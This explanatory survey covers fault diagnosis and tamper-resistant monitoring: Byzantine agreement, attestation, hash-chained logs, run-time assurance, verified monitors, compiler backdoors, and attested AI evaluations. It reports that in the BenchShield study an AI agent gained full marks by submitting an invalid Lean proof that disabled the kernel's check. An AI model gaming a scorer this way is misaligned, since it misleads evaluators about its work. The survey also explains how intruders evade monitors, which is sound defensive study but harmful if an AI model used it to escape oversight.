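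With four units, the sound ones can still agree if one is faulty. A sends its value to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If A is sound and D is faulty, B and C each have two correct values and at most one false one. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all sound and have the same three values, so they reach the same result.

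A system needs at least 3m + 1 units to cope with m faulty ones. If 3m were enough, three units could each simulate a third of them and so cope with one faulty unit among the three, which is impossible. Approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number. Lamport and colleagues show that agreeing on a time to within ten minutes is as hard as agreeing exactly.

The method also needs many messages, because units must relay what they receive from one another, including messages that have already been relayed. Sharing one value takes 9 messages among four units with one possible fault, 156 among seven units with two, and 3,609 among ten units with three. Messages must also arrive unaltered, and the receiver must be able to tell who sent each one and notice when one is missing.

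The five units in the table can therefore identify two faults if a trusted reader collects their verdicts. Without a trusted reader, the system would need seven units to be sure of agreeing on the table, because a faulty unit could send different verdicts to different receivers.

Signatures remove this requirement. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge a signature, the problem is solvable for any number of units and any number of faulty ones. In the three-unit case, C can no longer falsely report that A sent "sound", because it has no such message with A's signature. If A signs two different values, B and C can exchange the signed copies and detect the conflict.

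A signature shows who sent a verdict but not whether the verdict is correct. Signed messages let five units agree on a table of verdicts without a trusted reader, but identifying two faults from that table still takes five units and enough tests between them. Signatures also make the system depend on keeping keys secret, since an intruder who copies a unit's key can sign any message in that unit's name.

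### Diagnosing the perception of a self-driving car

The units in the 1967 model all do the same computation. Antonante and colleagues adapted the model to a self-driving car's perception software, whose modules do different jobs. Their example is a system that estimates the car's position and heading. Five of its eleven modules read the GPS receiver, a stored map, a laser scanner, a motion sensor and the cameras. Another five turn these data into estimates of where the car is or how far it has moved, and the last combines the estimates.

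Such modules can give wrong results without crashing. For instance, GPS is unreliable near tall buildings, and the module that estimates movement from camera images can make errors in crowded scenes.

The tests check whether the modules' outputs are plausible together, since different kinds of output can't be compared directly. The camera-based module can report the camera as faulty if an image is far too dark. The map module can report the GPS as faulty if it gives a position in the middle of a lake. The module that combines the estimates can flag one that doesn't fit with the rest.

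The example system is guaranteed to identify only one fault. It has enough modules (eleven) and enough testers for each (at least two) to identify two faults, but it fails the third condition. Outside their own group, eight of the modules test only the combining module. The other two, which process GPS data and locate the car on the map, therefore depend on each other and on the combining module for their tests, as D and E depended on each other and on C. If the combining module and one of these two fail together, the verdicts may not show which of the two has failed. Counting testers would not reveal this weakness, but a designer can still find it before the car is on the road.

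The paper also adds tests that compare a module's successive outputs, which should be close together because a car cannot jump several metres in a hundredth of a second. For the three modules that run 100 times a second, a single set of test results can identify one fault. When Antonante and colleagues link three successive sets with tests across time, they can identify three faults.

This gain is smaller for lasting faults. The combined verdicts can identify up to three brief faults, but the model treats each module at each moment as a separate unit, so one module that stays faulty through all three moments reaches that limit by itself.

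The 2020 paper analyses a design and reports no driving tests. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) followed it with *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, which reports simulator experiments on the obstacle detection in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They recreated several realistic failures, including ones where the software runs correctly but gives a wrong answer, as a neural network may do with an unfamiliar image.

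The researchers tried three kinds of method for inferring faults from the test results. One looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results, another calculates which faults are probable, and a third uses a neural network trained to predict them. Some of the methods were more accurate than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. They typically took less than five milliseconds. The approach can therefore work at driving speed, but the researchers chose the failures, and real roads may produce others that the tests do not detect.

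The 2022 paper also distinguishes faulty modules from wrong outputs. A system can rarely measure directly whether a module is faulty, but it can check whether an output is plausible. While the car is moving, knowing which output is wrong is more useful because the car can then avoid relying on it, whereas designers and regulators who investigate an accident have more use for knowing which module is at fault.

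### The limit on faults and the quality of the tests

The diagnosis theorems guarantee a correct answer only if the number of faults stays within the limit. Above the limit, the answer can be wrong. The ten verdicts in the table of five units, for example, can also arise if A, D and E are faulty and B and C are sound. B then correctly reports C as sound and D as faulty, and C correctly reports D and E as faulty. The reader would still conclude that B and C are the faulty ones, and an automatic repair program would replace the only two sound units.

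Frequent testing and repair make this unlikely when faults are independent. Suppose each unit fails about once in eleven years, like the detector in the earlier examples, and the system tests and repairs all five every hour. The chance that three fail independently within the same hour is about 1 in 100 trillion. If one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables all five, the chance rises to about 1 in a million per hour, or once in a little over a century. The guarantee depends mostly on how often separate checkers fail together, which has to be measured by experiment. The limit is even less dependable against an intruder, because someone who can alter two units can often alter a third.

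The theorems also require complete tests, meaning that a sound tester detects every fault in the unit it tests. Real tests fall short of this, and Antonante and colleagues note that each of theirs can detect only some of the possible failures. In the five-unit table, three correct verdicts point to the faulty units: A's verdicts on B and C, and E's verdict on B. If each test detects 90% of faults and the misses are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%.

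The table sometimes shows that a test missed a fault. If A's test had missed the fault in C, no combination of two or fewer faults would fit the table, so the reader would know that something was wrong with the tests or the limit. But if all five units are detectors that miss glass walls, and no test includes a glass wall, all ten verdicts in the table will be "sound" and the robot will drive into the glass.

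## Theory and design: keeping a monitor unaltered and proving it correct

Mutual testing gives little protection against an intruder who can alter several checkers. Designers can instead make a single checker hard to alter and prove as much as possible about its code.

### Three conditions for a trustworthy checker

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out what such a checker needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a hostile user with a valid account could write a program that changed the operating system. The report recommends a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

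Anderson draws the permissions as a table of programs and the things they use. For the delivery robot, the table might look like this.

| Program | Range readings | Detector's code and threshold | Scoring rule | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | read | none | none | request a movement |
| Detector | read | run | none | refuse a movement |
| Scorer | none | none | run | none |
| Updater | none | replace | replace | none |

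The robot's operating system enforces the table, so it is the reference monitor. The detector has a similar role towards the planner, because it checks movements and can refuse them. The three conditions therefore apply to both.

A tamper-proof detector needs more than a write-protected file. If the planner can stop the detector's process and start another under the same name, the original file is intact but the original detector is no longer running. The updater is designed to be able to replace the detector, so it is part of the trusted base.

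An unaltered detector can still fail to check every movement. If the planner commands the motors directly and the detector only posts alarms for it to read, a fast mode that skips the alarms lets the planner drive unchecked. The detector therefore has to sit between the planner and the motors and approve every command before it reaches them. Anderson adds that any programs exempt from checking become part of the security mechanism and have to be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly analysed as the rest. Similarly, protecting the scorer achieves little if the planner can learn from a number that came from somewhere else.

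A checker's size matters because testing alone can't show that it is secure. Anderson notes that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is unknown. An engineer can consider every case in a two-hundred-line program that compares a laser sweep with a stored map, but not in a neural network with millions of weights, even if the network recognises obstacles better.

The report applies the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on a supervisor, GCOS III, for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement turned off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could be counted as the checker instead, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. A short detector that runs under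 a general-purpose operating system has the same weakness today, because it depends on millions of lines of code that nobody has fully checked.

Anderson's conditions also leave things such as user identification, protected communications and physical security to other measures.

### Measured start-up and attestation

Permissions protect the detector only while the operating system is running, so someone could replace the detector's file while the robot is switched off. *Measured start-up* makes this change detectable by recording a fingerprint of each program before it runs.

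The fingerprint comes from a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, its *digest*. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. In this setting, engineers call the digest a *measurement*.

A security chip stores the measurements in a register that software cannot set freely. Software can only *extend* it, which means that the chip joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

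new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Restarting the machine resets the register to a known value. On the robot, firmware in read-only memory measures the boot loader, extends the register, and then starts the boot loader. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the detector. No program can prevent its own measurement, because the previous program measures it before starting it.

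To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces a real hash function with a rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone has raised the detector's threshold to fifty metres.

| Program | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 385 | 269 | 385 | 269 |
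| Detector | 631 | 514 | 862 | 745 |

A server in the building then requests an *attestation* by sending the robot a fresh random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the value with the approved 514. The value is 745, so the robot has not loaded the approved software. The random number stops an intruder from reusing a signed report from last week. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this as preventing replay attacks.

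The altered detector could try to repair the register by extending it again. Under the toy rule this is easy, because a further measurement of 299 brings 745 back to 514. With a real hash function that gives 256-bit digests, finding such a measurement would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. An intruder might instead alter the operating system to report 631 whatever the detector's file contains. But the boot loader has already measured the altered operating system, and if that measurement is 940, the register ends at 399 instead of 514. To leave no trace, the intruder has to corrupt the read-only firmware or the chip, which the method trusts without checking.

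A wrong final value doesn't show which program changed. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that Linux therefore logs the name and digest of each file it measures and extends the register with every entry. The server recomputes the register from the log and compares the result with the signed value. If they match, the server can rely on the log and use it to find which program changed, because editing the log would have caused a mismatch.

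*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tests the same principle for an AI agent. The experimenters extended a register with a different digest, as if someone had swapped the agent's model. The signature was still valid, but the register no longer matched the reference, so the check classed the evidence as contested. The experimenters used a stand-in digest instead of measuring a real model and left a trial with a physical security chip for later, so the test confirms the logic but not the security of any device.

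### What a matching measurement leaves open

Attestation describes software as it was when the machine loaded it. If an intruder exploits a bug and overwrites the threshold in the running detector's memory, the register still holds 514. In the 2017 Triton attack, for instance, intruders added code to safety controllers that were already running. The Linux log catches a file replaced later if the system measures the file again when opening it, but it does not catch a changed number in memory. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an attested AI agent can also acquire new tools without giving any sign of it.

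Loading the right detector doesn't guarantee that it runs, either. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger check called *proof of execution*. The server sends a challenge, the device runs a named function, and the trusted part of the device issues signed evidence only if the function finished after the challenge arrived. This evidence shows that the robot ran its comparison after the challenge, but not that the planner waited for the comparison before every movement, which Anderson's conditions require.

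Bad inputs also leave the register unchanged. If the range sensor reads 30% too long, every digest is still correct even though the distances are all wrong.

Attestation also doesn't help if the code was already wrong when its owner approved it. A detector that misses glass walls still matches the approved measurement on every robot in the fleet. Imamura writes that a digest identifies a program but doesn't guarantee what the program does. When a supplier keeps its code secret, the customer can't even tell which program the approved digest belongs to.

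Imamura's remedy uses a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The supplier runs an agreed set of code checks inside one, and the hardware signs the results together with the digest of the source code. A second protected program compiles the source and signs the link between the source and the compiled program. A customer can then confirm, without seeing the code, that the running program came from source code that produced those results. The prototype implements only part of this design, running a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script and signing the results.

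A supplier could still run many checks and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to prescribe the checks themselves. The design also depends on keeping the signing keys secret, but Imamura cites an attack that extracts them from current hardware with equipment costing under a thousand dollars, which lets the attacker forge reports. He therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines that issue the certificates. A delivery robot's own attestations are harder to protect in this way because it operates in corridors where anyone can reach it.

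### Logs that reveal later changes

Read-only memory provides *tamper resistance* by making alterations hard to carry out. Measured start-up makes them detectable afterwards, which is called *tamper evidence*. The robot's logs also need tamper evidence, since an intruder who changes the detector will want to remove the record of the change.

In a *hash-chained log*, each entry has a link, the hash of the previous link joined to that entry. Suppose the log contains an alarm at 9:00, a change of threshold at 9:05 and a completed delivery at 9:10, with digests of 120, 305 and 410. Under the toy rule, the links are 120, 145 and 425. If someone deletes the 9:05 entry, recomputing the delivery's link gives 250, but the log has 425.

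An intruder who knows the rule can write 250 there. A plain chain therefore protects the log only if the latest link is also stored somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, added a secret that changes with each entry. The robot and a trusted server start with the same key. For each entry, the robot uses its current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Because the hash is impractical to reverse, an intruder who takes over at 9:20 can find the current key but can't work back to the one from 9:05. The server can recompute every key from the first and will detect if anyone has rewritten an earlier entry.

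The intruder can still write false entries with valid codes from 9:20 onwards. He can also cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter log that is still valid, so the owner notices only if she knows how long the log should be. If the robot sends its latest link to the server every minute, at most about a minute of entries can be removed undetected. The method also requires the robot to write the entry about the intrusion before the intruder gets the key. If the detector misses a chair, the log will contain a correctly chained record that the corridor was clear.

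### A small monitor that can override a large controller

The robot's planner is too large and changes too often for anyone to verify it completely. *Run-time assurance* leaves the planner unverified and adds a small, carefully checked monitor that can take control away from it. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) traces the idea partly to Simplex, a design from the 1990s. A Simplex system has a capable but unverified controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch that hands control to the trusted one while it can still keep the system safe.

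On the robot, the simple controller only needs to brake. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres a second, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 1.125 metres while braking. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.15 metres between checks. The switch must therefore brake whenever an obstacle is within 1.575 metres. If the obstacle stands still, this rule prevents a collision whatever the planner does, so an engineer can check the rule without reading the planner's code.

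The guarantee depends on the accuracy of a few numbers and of the sensor. If the sensor overstates distances by 30%, a chair is about 1.21 metres away when the reading is 1.575 metres. The robot brakes as designed but still hits the chair at about 0.65 metres a second.

A crashed monitor cannot override anything, so the motors can be designed to run only while they receive a permission signal that the monitor renews after every completed check. Like a watchdog timer, this stops the robot if the monitor crashes, and it also prevents the planner from bypassing the check.

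Run-time assurance needs a safe fallback action and a property that a small program can check in time. Stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, but a drone cannot stop its rotors in mid-air. Quality is also hard to check this way, because few tasks have a simple formula for it. For example, the switch can keep the robot from hitting people, but it can't tell whether the parcel is going to the right person.

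### Proving that a monitor's code matches its specification

Goodloe points out in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that a runtime monitor protects a system only if the monitor can be trusted. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot. An engineer states the conditions to watch for, and a compiler generates the monitor as a C program. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a prototype tool that translates written requirements into Copilot.

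A Copilot monitor can be wrong because its specification doesn't express what the engineers wanted, or because the generated C doesn't do what the specification states. *Assuring the Guardians* (Laurent, Goodloe and Pike, 2015) addresses errors in the specification with a tool that automatically checks whether a monitor satisfies stated properties. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the generated code with CopilotVerifier, which runs alongside the compiler and tries to prove that each C program behaves like its specification.

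Their main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The specification represents the temperatures as an endless sequence, while the C program stores them in five memory slots and overwrites the oldest value with each new one. The proof has to show that both always lead to the same action.

CopilotVerifier first checks that the five starting values agree. It then assumes that the two programs agree at an arbitrary moment and uses symbols to represent all possible past and new temperatures. After one step, it checks that the stored values still agree and that both programs trigger the same actions with the same data. If the programs agree at the start and every step preserves that agreement, they agree for as long as the monitor runs. This resembles proof by induction, and computer scientists call such a step-by-step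 correspondence a *bisimulation*.

For the thermostat, this takes 5 small proofs about the starting values and 44 about the step. Of the 44, 10 concern stored values, 30 confirm that the program stays within its allotted memory, and 4 concern the heating commands. An automatic solver handles them all. The tool can also show either that the monitor never crashes or that the C program crashes only on inputs where the specification is also undefined.

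The work found errors in Copilot. For example, the specification defined the sign of zero as 0, but the sign function in the generated C returned 1. A monitor that used this function could have given a wrong result when a value reached zero. Other bugs involved unsafe use of memory and incorrect C. Copilot's developers have since fixed all of these bugs.

The project took just under a year, whereas fully verified compilers have tended to take several people several years. Scott and colleagues saved effort by checking each generated program instead of proving the compiler correct for every input, so users have to run the tool again for each new monitor. Copilot also makes the proofs easier, because its generated code has no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory. The result is good evidence that small monitors of this sort are practical to verify, but it says little about how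 much work it would take to verify a detector that learns.

A successful proof also leaves many possible failures uncovered. In one case study, a monitor warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. Its four thresholds for distance and time are set outside the program, so somebody could enter a dangerous value without invalidating the proof. The proof covers the call that reports a violation but not the code that responds to it, which the engineers who install the monitor write themselves. If that code does nothing, the drone will stay on a collision course even after the monitor reports it. The proof also assumes that CopilotVerifier's model of how C programs behave, the solver, and the tools that later translate the checked code into instructions for the drone's processor are all correct.

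### Corrupted compilers and their detection

An attacker can exploit that last translation. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that detects when it is compiling the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password to the result. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself, and inserts the code for both behaviours into that version. The attacker can then remove the malicious code from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but every new version built with the corrupted compiler is corrupted too.

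The same trick could make the robot's detector ignore one kind of obstacle, even if the source code was correct and a proof about it was valid. Attestation wouldn't help if the owner had built the approved version with the corrupted compiler, because the approved digest would then belong to the corrupted detector. Imamura acknowledges that a malicious compiler inside the protected build environment would defeat his scheme, and relies on outside inspection to find such a compiler. Anderson foresaw the general problem in 1972 and asked developers either to certify that their compilers contained no hidden entry points or to check the compilers' output independently.

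Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how a second compiler can provide such a check. Suppose an engineer suspects compiler A and has its source code. The engineer compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting compiler contains different instructions from A, because B generates code differently, but it should behave as A's source prescribes. The engineer then uses it to compile A's source again. If compilation always gives the same output for the same input, this second result should be identical to A, bit for bit, whereas a hidden trick in A would make the two differ.

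Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used C compiler GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. Compiler B can have bugs and even malicious code, provided they don't affect this test in the same way as those in A. The engineer therefore no longer has to trust any one compiler completely, but still has to trust that nobody has corrupted both in matching ways. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source itself for malicious code.

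### Why no program can recognise every hostile program

A more ambitious defence would check whether each new program is hostile. The robot could then let its planner submit new versions of the detector and accept only the harmless ones. Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no such check can be correct for every program.

No inspector can always finish and correctly decide whether a program is hostile. Suppose one could. An attacker could then write a program that runs the inspector on the program's own code, does nothing if the result is "hostile", and spreads itself as a virus if the result is "harmless". The inspector would be wrong about this program in both cases.

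The proof applies only to an inspector that has to classify all programs correctly. Engineers can still prove one particular monitor safe, as Scott and colleagues did, or restrict programs to a simple language in which proofs are easier. Attestation avoids the question by accepting only programs on an approved list. An inspector can also reject whatever it can't prove safe, so that it never accepts a hostile program but refuses some good ones. This policy is probably right for a robot that rewrites parts of its own monitoring, though some real improvements to the detector will have to wait for a person to approve them.

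### Attested evaluation of AI systems

AI developers often test their models on their own computers, so an outsider may have no way of knowing which model took the test or whether anyone changed the scoring. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) apply attestation to this problem. The developer loads an encrypted model into a trusted execution environment, and an auditor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The hardware then signs a statement that links the digests of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log, and a user can later confirm that the model she is using is the one that received that score.

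The researchers tried this on a small language model with 500 prompts from each of three tests. Their protected environment had no graphics processor, the chip that normally runs such models. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost on an ordinary processor without the protected environment.

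To fit the model in, they also had to store its numbers at lower precision. This reduced model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the graphics processor, so its signed score only approximates the full model's. Both problems should shrink as hardware improves. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times, though at that time the protection could not span multiple processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between processors, which allows the method to be used with larger models.

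Attestation can cover a monitor's individual judgements too. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), one AI model checks whether another's output leaks sensitive information. A signed record identifies the monitor and the output it judged, so nobody can attach a favourable verdict to a different output, though the monitor may still have judged wrongly.

When the system under test is an agent that can edit files and run commands, the route from its work to its score needs protection as well. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of this route, from setting up the task to releasing the result. The model has six rules, including that the agent must not see hidden answers or alter the scorer, that the reported score must come from the scorer's output, and that a crash must never count as a pass. A program explored the model's possible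 states to check that a properly protected evaluation never breaks a rule and that an honest agent can still finish, since a system that blocked every agent would be safe but useless. When the researchers switched off a protection, they expected the program to find a sequence of events that broke the corresponding rule.

These checks cover the model of an evaluation, not the computers that run it. Zheng and colleagues therefore state that they trust the evaluation machine, its operating system, the software that isolates the agent, and their own checking components. During a real test, these checking components record events and compare them with the rules.

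The structural checks could not establish a seventh requirement, that a passing result must mean what the test's designers intended. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose central program, the kernel, checks each proof. The scorer ran in a separate environment that the agent could not change. The agent submitted a file that contained an invalid proof and turned off the kernel's check. The scorer rebuilt the file as instructed and gave it full marks. Separating the agent's permissions from the scorer's did not prevent this, because the permitted submission could change what the scorer checked.

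Cryptography can remove even the chip from the trusted base. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaks. A *zero-knowledge proof* can instead show mathematically that a stated computation produced a given output, without revealing the model. However, the most efficient system that the paper cites for full proofs takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce one as an ordinary installation takes to process the prompt. Such systems also prove the computation of a simplified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and its results can differ from those of the deployed model on long texts. Fast, exact proofs could make the trusted base very small, but somebody would still have to trust the program that checks them and decide whether the right computation was proved.

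## Experiments: programs built to repair their own monitoring

Engineers can prove a small monitor correct, but a monitor that learns a model of the whole system is usually too large for that. Some researchers have therefore built programs that look for and repair faults in their own monitoring while they run. Kennedy and Sloman published the most direct attempt in 2002 and 2003, and Kennedy extended it in 2008. Their prototypes implement the ring of meta-levels that watch one another, with no unchecked level at the top.

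### The Treasure world

The experiments took place in a simple simulated world called Treasure, which Kennedy describes. An autonomous vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges regularly. Collected treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if that value falls below a minimum. Unlike the delivery robot, the vehicle can't protect itself by stopping whenever something looks wrong, because the value would fall below the minimum if it stopped for too long.

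The vehicle's software is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule might turn the vehicle when there is a ditch ahead. The rules belong to modules for sensing, perception, reasoning, acting and other functions, including monitoring. A meta-level can read a trace of the rules that recently fired, meaning their conditions held and their actions ran.

The researchers planted faults in the vehicle's perception so that it failed to detect a nearby ditch. They also planted faults in the components that detect and repair faults. An intruder has good reason to attack both, since a working repair component would soon undo the damage to perception.

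The prototype had two agents with identical copies of the object level, and each agent had its own meta-level. Each meta-level could inspect and change the other meta-level, but neither could directly reach the other agent's object level. If an attacker altered one agent's perception and also disabled its meta-level, the other meta-level couldn't repair the perception directly. It had to restore the disabled meta-level, which could then repair the perception. In the fuller design that Kennedy proposed in 2008, both meta-levels monitor the same object level, so either could repair it.

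### Two signs of a fault

Each meta-level has a model of normal processing, made up of the patterns in which rules fire during different activities. It decides that a group of rules has failed and needs repair only if their pattern is unfamiliar and the vehicle's situation also worsens unexpectedly. Treasure always loses value, so a falling total can be normal and counts only if the fall is unexpected.

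The prototype's anomaly detectors compare traces with the model. Separate quality evaluators monitor how well the vehicle performs and can provide evidence that its performance has worsened.

Requiring both signs reduces false alarms but can delay the detection of real faults. In an example with invented figures, when nothing is wrong, the trace looks unusual in 5% of periods and the situation worsens unexpectedly in 4%. A detector that relied on the trace alone would give 50 false alarms in 1,000 periods, while one that required both signs would give only 2 if the signs are independent. If a fault makes the trace unusual 90% of the time and, independently, does visible harm within the period 60% of the time, requiring both signs catches 54% of faults in that period instead of 90%. The missed faults include those that have not yet done visible harm, as when a vehicle can no longer see ditches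 but has not come near one.

The two signs are also unlikely to be independent. A new kind of ditch in the world may cause the vehicle both to lose treasure and to fire its rules in an unfamiliar order, even though every rule works as its designers intended.

In what Kennedy calls *reactive repair*, a meta-level that decides a component has failed immediately replaces that component with a trusted backup. This is fast because the meta-level doesn't need to determine whether a bug or an intruder caused the fault. But the backup restores only what was there before, so it will also miss the new kind of ditch. Kennedy accepts that a system will often have to explain a failure before it can plan the right repair. The backups also have to be stored out of an intruder's reach, so a design without a trusted top level still depends on trusted storage.

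The two-sign rule is less suitable for faults in the monitoring, because a disabled fault detector does not make the treasure lose value. If the system waited for visible harm before repairing the detector, the fault would stay latent until something else went wrong. An intruder could also alter the quality evaluator so that it always reported good performance, and then no fault would show both signs. Kennedy and Sloman try to address these problems by giving the system a model of all its components, including those that do the monitoring.

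### How each meta-level learned the other's behaviour

A meta-level can only recognise a fault in another if it knows how the other normally behaves. The program learns this by finding classes of activity in its own traces, a method from *Acquiring a Self-Model to Enable Autonomous Recovery from Faults and Intrusions* (Kennedy and Sloman, 2002). For two meta-levels, Kennedy divides the training into three phases.

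1. In a protected environment, both meta-levels observe the object level in situations it has already learned to handle, and each builds a model of its normal operation.
2. The environment now allows attacks, but only on the object level. One meta-level detects and repairs the damage while the other observes its trace and learns what a working repair looks like. They then change places.
3. The environment allows any attack. Each meta-level uses what it learned in the second phase to detect and repair faults in the other.

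The second phase needs real attacks because repair rules fire only when there is something to repair. A meta-level that had monitored the other meta-level only when there were no attacks would not have observed most of its important work, and might then treat the first genuine repair as a fault.

The method assumes that a meta-level behaves in much the same way when it repairs another meta-level as when it repairs the object level. Training includes repairs to the object level but not to other meta-levels, so the meta-levels have to generalise from the object-level repairs. Kennedy argues that this is reasonable if the same rules carry out both kinds of repair. If the assumption is wrong, a faulty meta-level under repair might classify the repair as unfamiliar and try to undo it.

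The need for a protected period limits where the method can be used. If hostile code is present during the first phase, the meta-levels learn to treat it as normal. If the vehicle's work later changes, they may need another protected period to learn the new patterns, which is hard to arrange for a machine already in service. A robot's owner could retrain it overnight in a closed building, but would have to be sure that nobody had already altered it.

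### What recovered

Kennedy and Sloman report that the system could recover from some kinds of hostile code that caused it to make wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components were also disabled. This shows that one part of a monitoring layer can restore another without outside help, which is an advance on a design whose repair code has to survive every attack.

If an attack disables both meta-levels at once, neither is left to repair the other. The researchers injected the faults themselves, so the result may not hold against an intruder who has studied the design and starts with the backups or with the program that records the traces.

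Kennedy's 2008 account describes the repairs as successful but gives no count of the attacks or recoveries, so their reliability is hard to judge. Even 20 recoveries in 20 attempts would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, and five in five with a rate as high as 45%. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such repairs are possible, but very little evidence of how often they would work.

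### Three meta-levels and a vote

If two meta-levels each flag the other as faulty, the system can't tell which one is right, since identifying one faulty unit takes at least three units. In her 2003 doctoral thesis, Kennedy extended the training to three meta-levels, each of which monitors the other two. A meta-level may intervene only if a majority votes for it, so that a single faulty one can't impose a harmful repair.

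The vote makes the meta-levels harder to learn because voting is now part of their correct behaviour. Each must learn how the others vote as well as how they detect and repair faults, so during training the meta-levels must go through the reasoning and actions of a real vote. There are also more relationships to learn. Two meta-levels have two, since each observes the other, while three have six and ten would have 90.

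Kennedy reports that this training worked in the experiment's restricted world but remains a significant challenge for large real systems. She trained the meta-levels one after another and expects that a larger system would have to train them in parallel.

### Disagreement, oscillation and cost

Sound meta-levels can reach different diagnoses too. One may trace an error in the vehicle's reasoning to a certain step, while the other finds that step correct and traces the error to a later one. Kennedy points out that the second meta-level needs a different model of the object level to have grounds for disputing the first. With the same model and methods, both would make the same mistake and agree. Their models would differ if, for example, one followed the order in which rules fire and the other compared snapshots of the program's short-term memory.

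This conflicts with the training method. Using the same rules for several jobs keeps the meta-levels simple enough to learn and helps predict their behaviour at one job from their behaviour at another. But the more the meta-levels share, the more likely they are to fail together. Kennedy suggests that the three-phase method could also teach them different kinds of model, but the object levels in her prototype were identical copies, and the 2008 proposal for different models includes no experiment.

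Disagreement can also lead to oscillation, in which one meta-level makes a change, another reverses it, and the vehicle makes no progress. In Kennedy's remedy, the first meta-level to reach a decision announces it, which stops the others from acting. They can evaluate the repair only after it has made some progress, so they don't reverse it at once. She accepts that slower oscillation may still occur.

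The remedy works for accidental errors, but hostile code in a meta-level could announce its decision first. Kennedy recognises that such code can do rapid damage, not just fail to correct a problem, and turns to majority voting for this case. But a vote takes time, and it works only if something outside the hostile meta-level can make it wait for the result. Whatever enforces the wait also becomes part of the trusted base.

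Kennedy proposes measuring both the extra computing time that monitoring takes and the harm that needless interventions do to the task. The number of connections also grows quickly as components are added. If every meta-level monitors every other component, a system with two meta-levels and one object-level component needs four connections, while one with five meta-levels and 20 object-level components needs 120.

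Kennedy would disable a connection when enough meta-levels agree that it has been unproductive. This is sensible for a connection that keeps causing useless interventions, but risky for one that monitors a backup. A backup may go years without a fault, so the connection looks unproductive even though nothing else would reveal a fault if one occurred.

### The Metacognitive Loop

Another group of researchers concentrated on systems that fail when their surroundings change. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, by Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis (2005), describes a vehicle in a driverless race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect, and a satellite that turned away from Earth on command and then could not receive a command to turn back. The vehicle could have done better just by detecting that it was making no progress, and the satellite by detecting that it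 had stopped receiving signals from Earth, even without diagnosing the problem.

Anderson and Perlis call their remedy the *Metacognitive Loop*. It notes when something departs from expectations, assesses what might be wrong, and guides a response into place. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) presents a general version that engineers can attach to different programs. The program declares the expected effects of its actions, and the loop checks for violations.

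One example is a program that learns by trial and error to find rewards on an eight-by-eight grid. When it moves into a square with a reward, it expects to receive the reward, one position reading to fall by one, and the other to stay the same. If someone has moved the reward, both position readings match what it expected, but no reward arrives.

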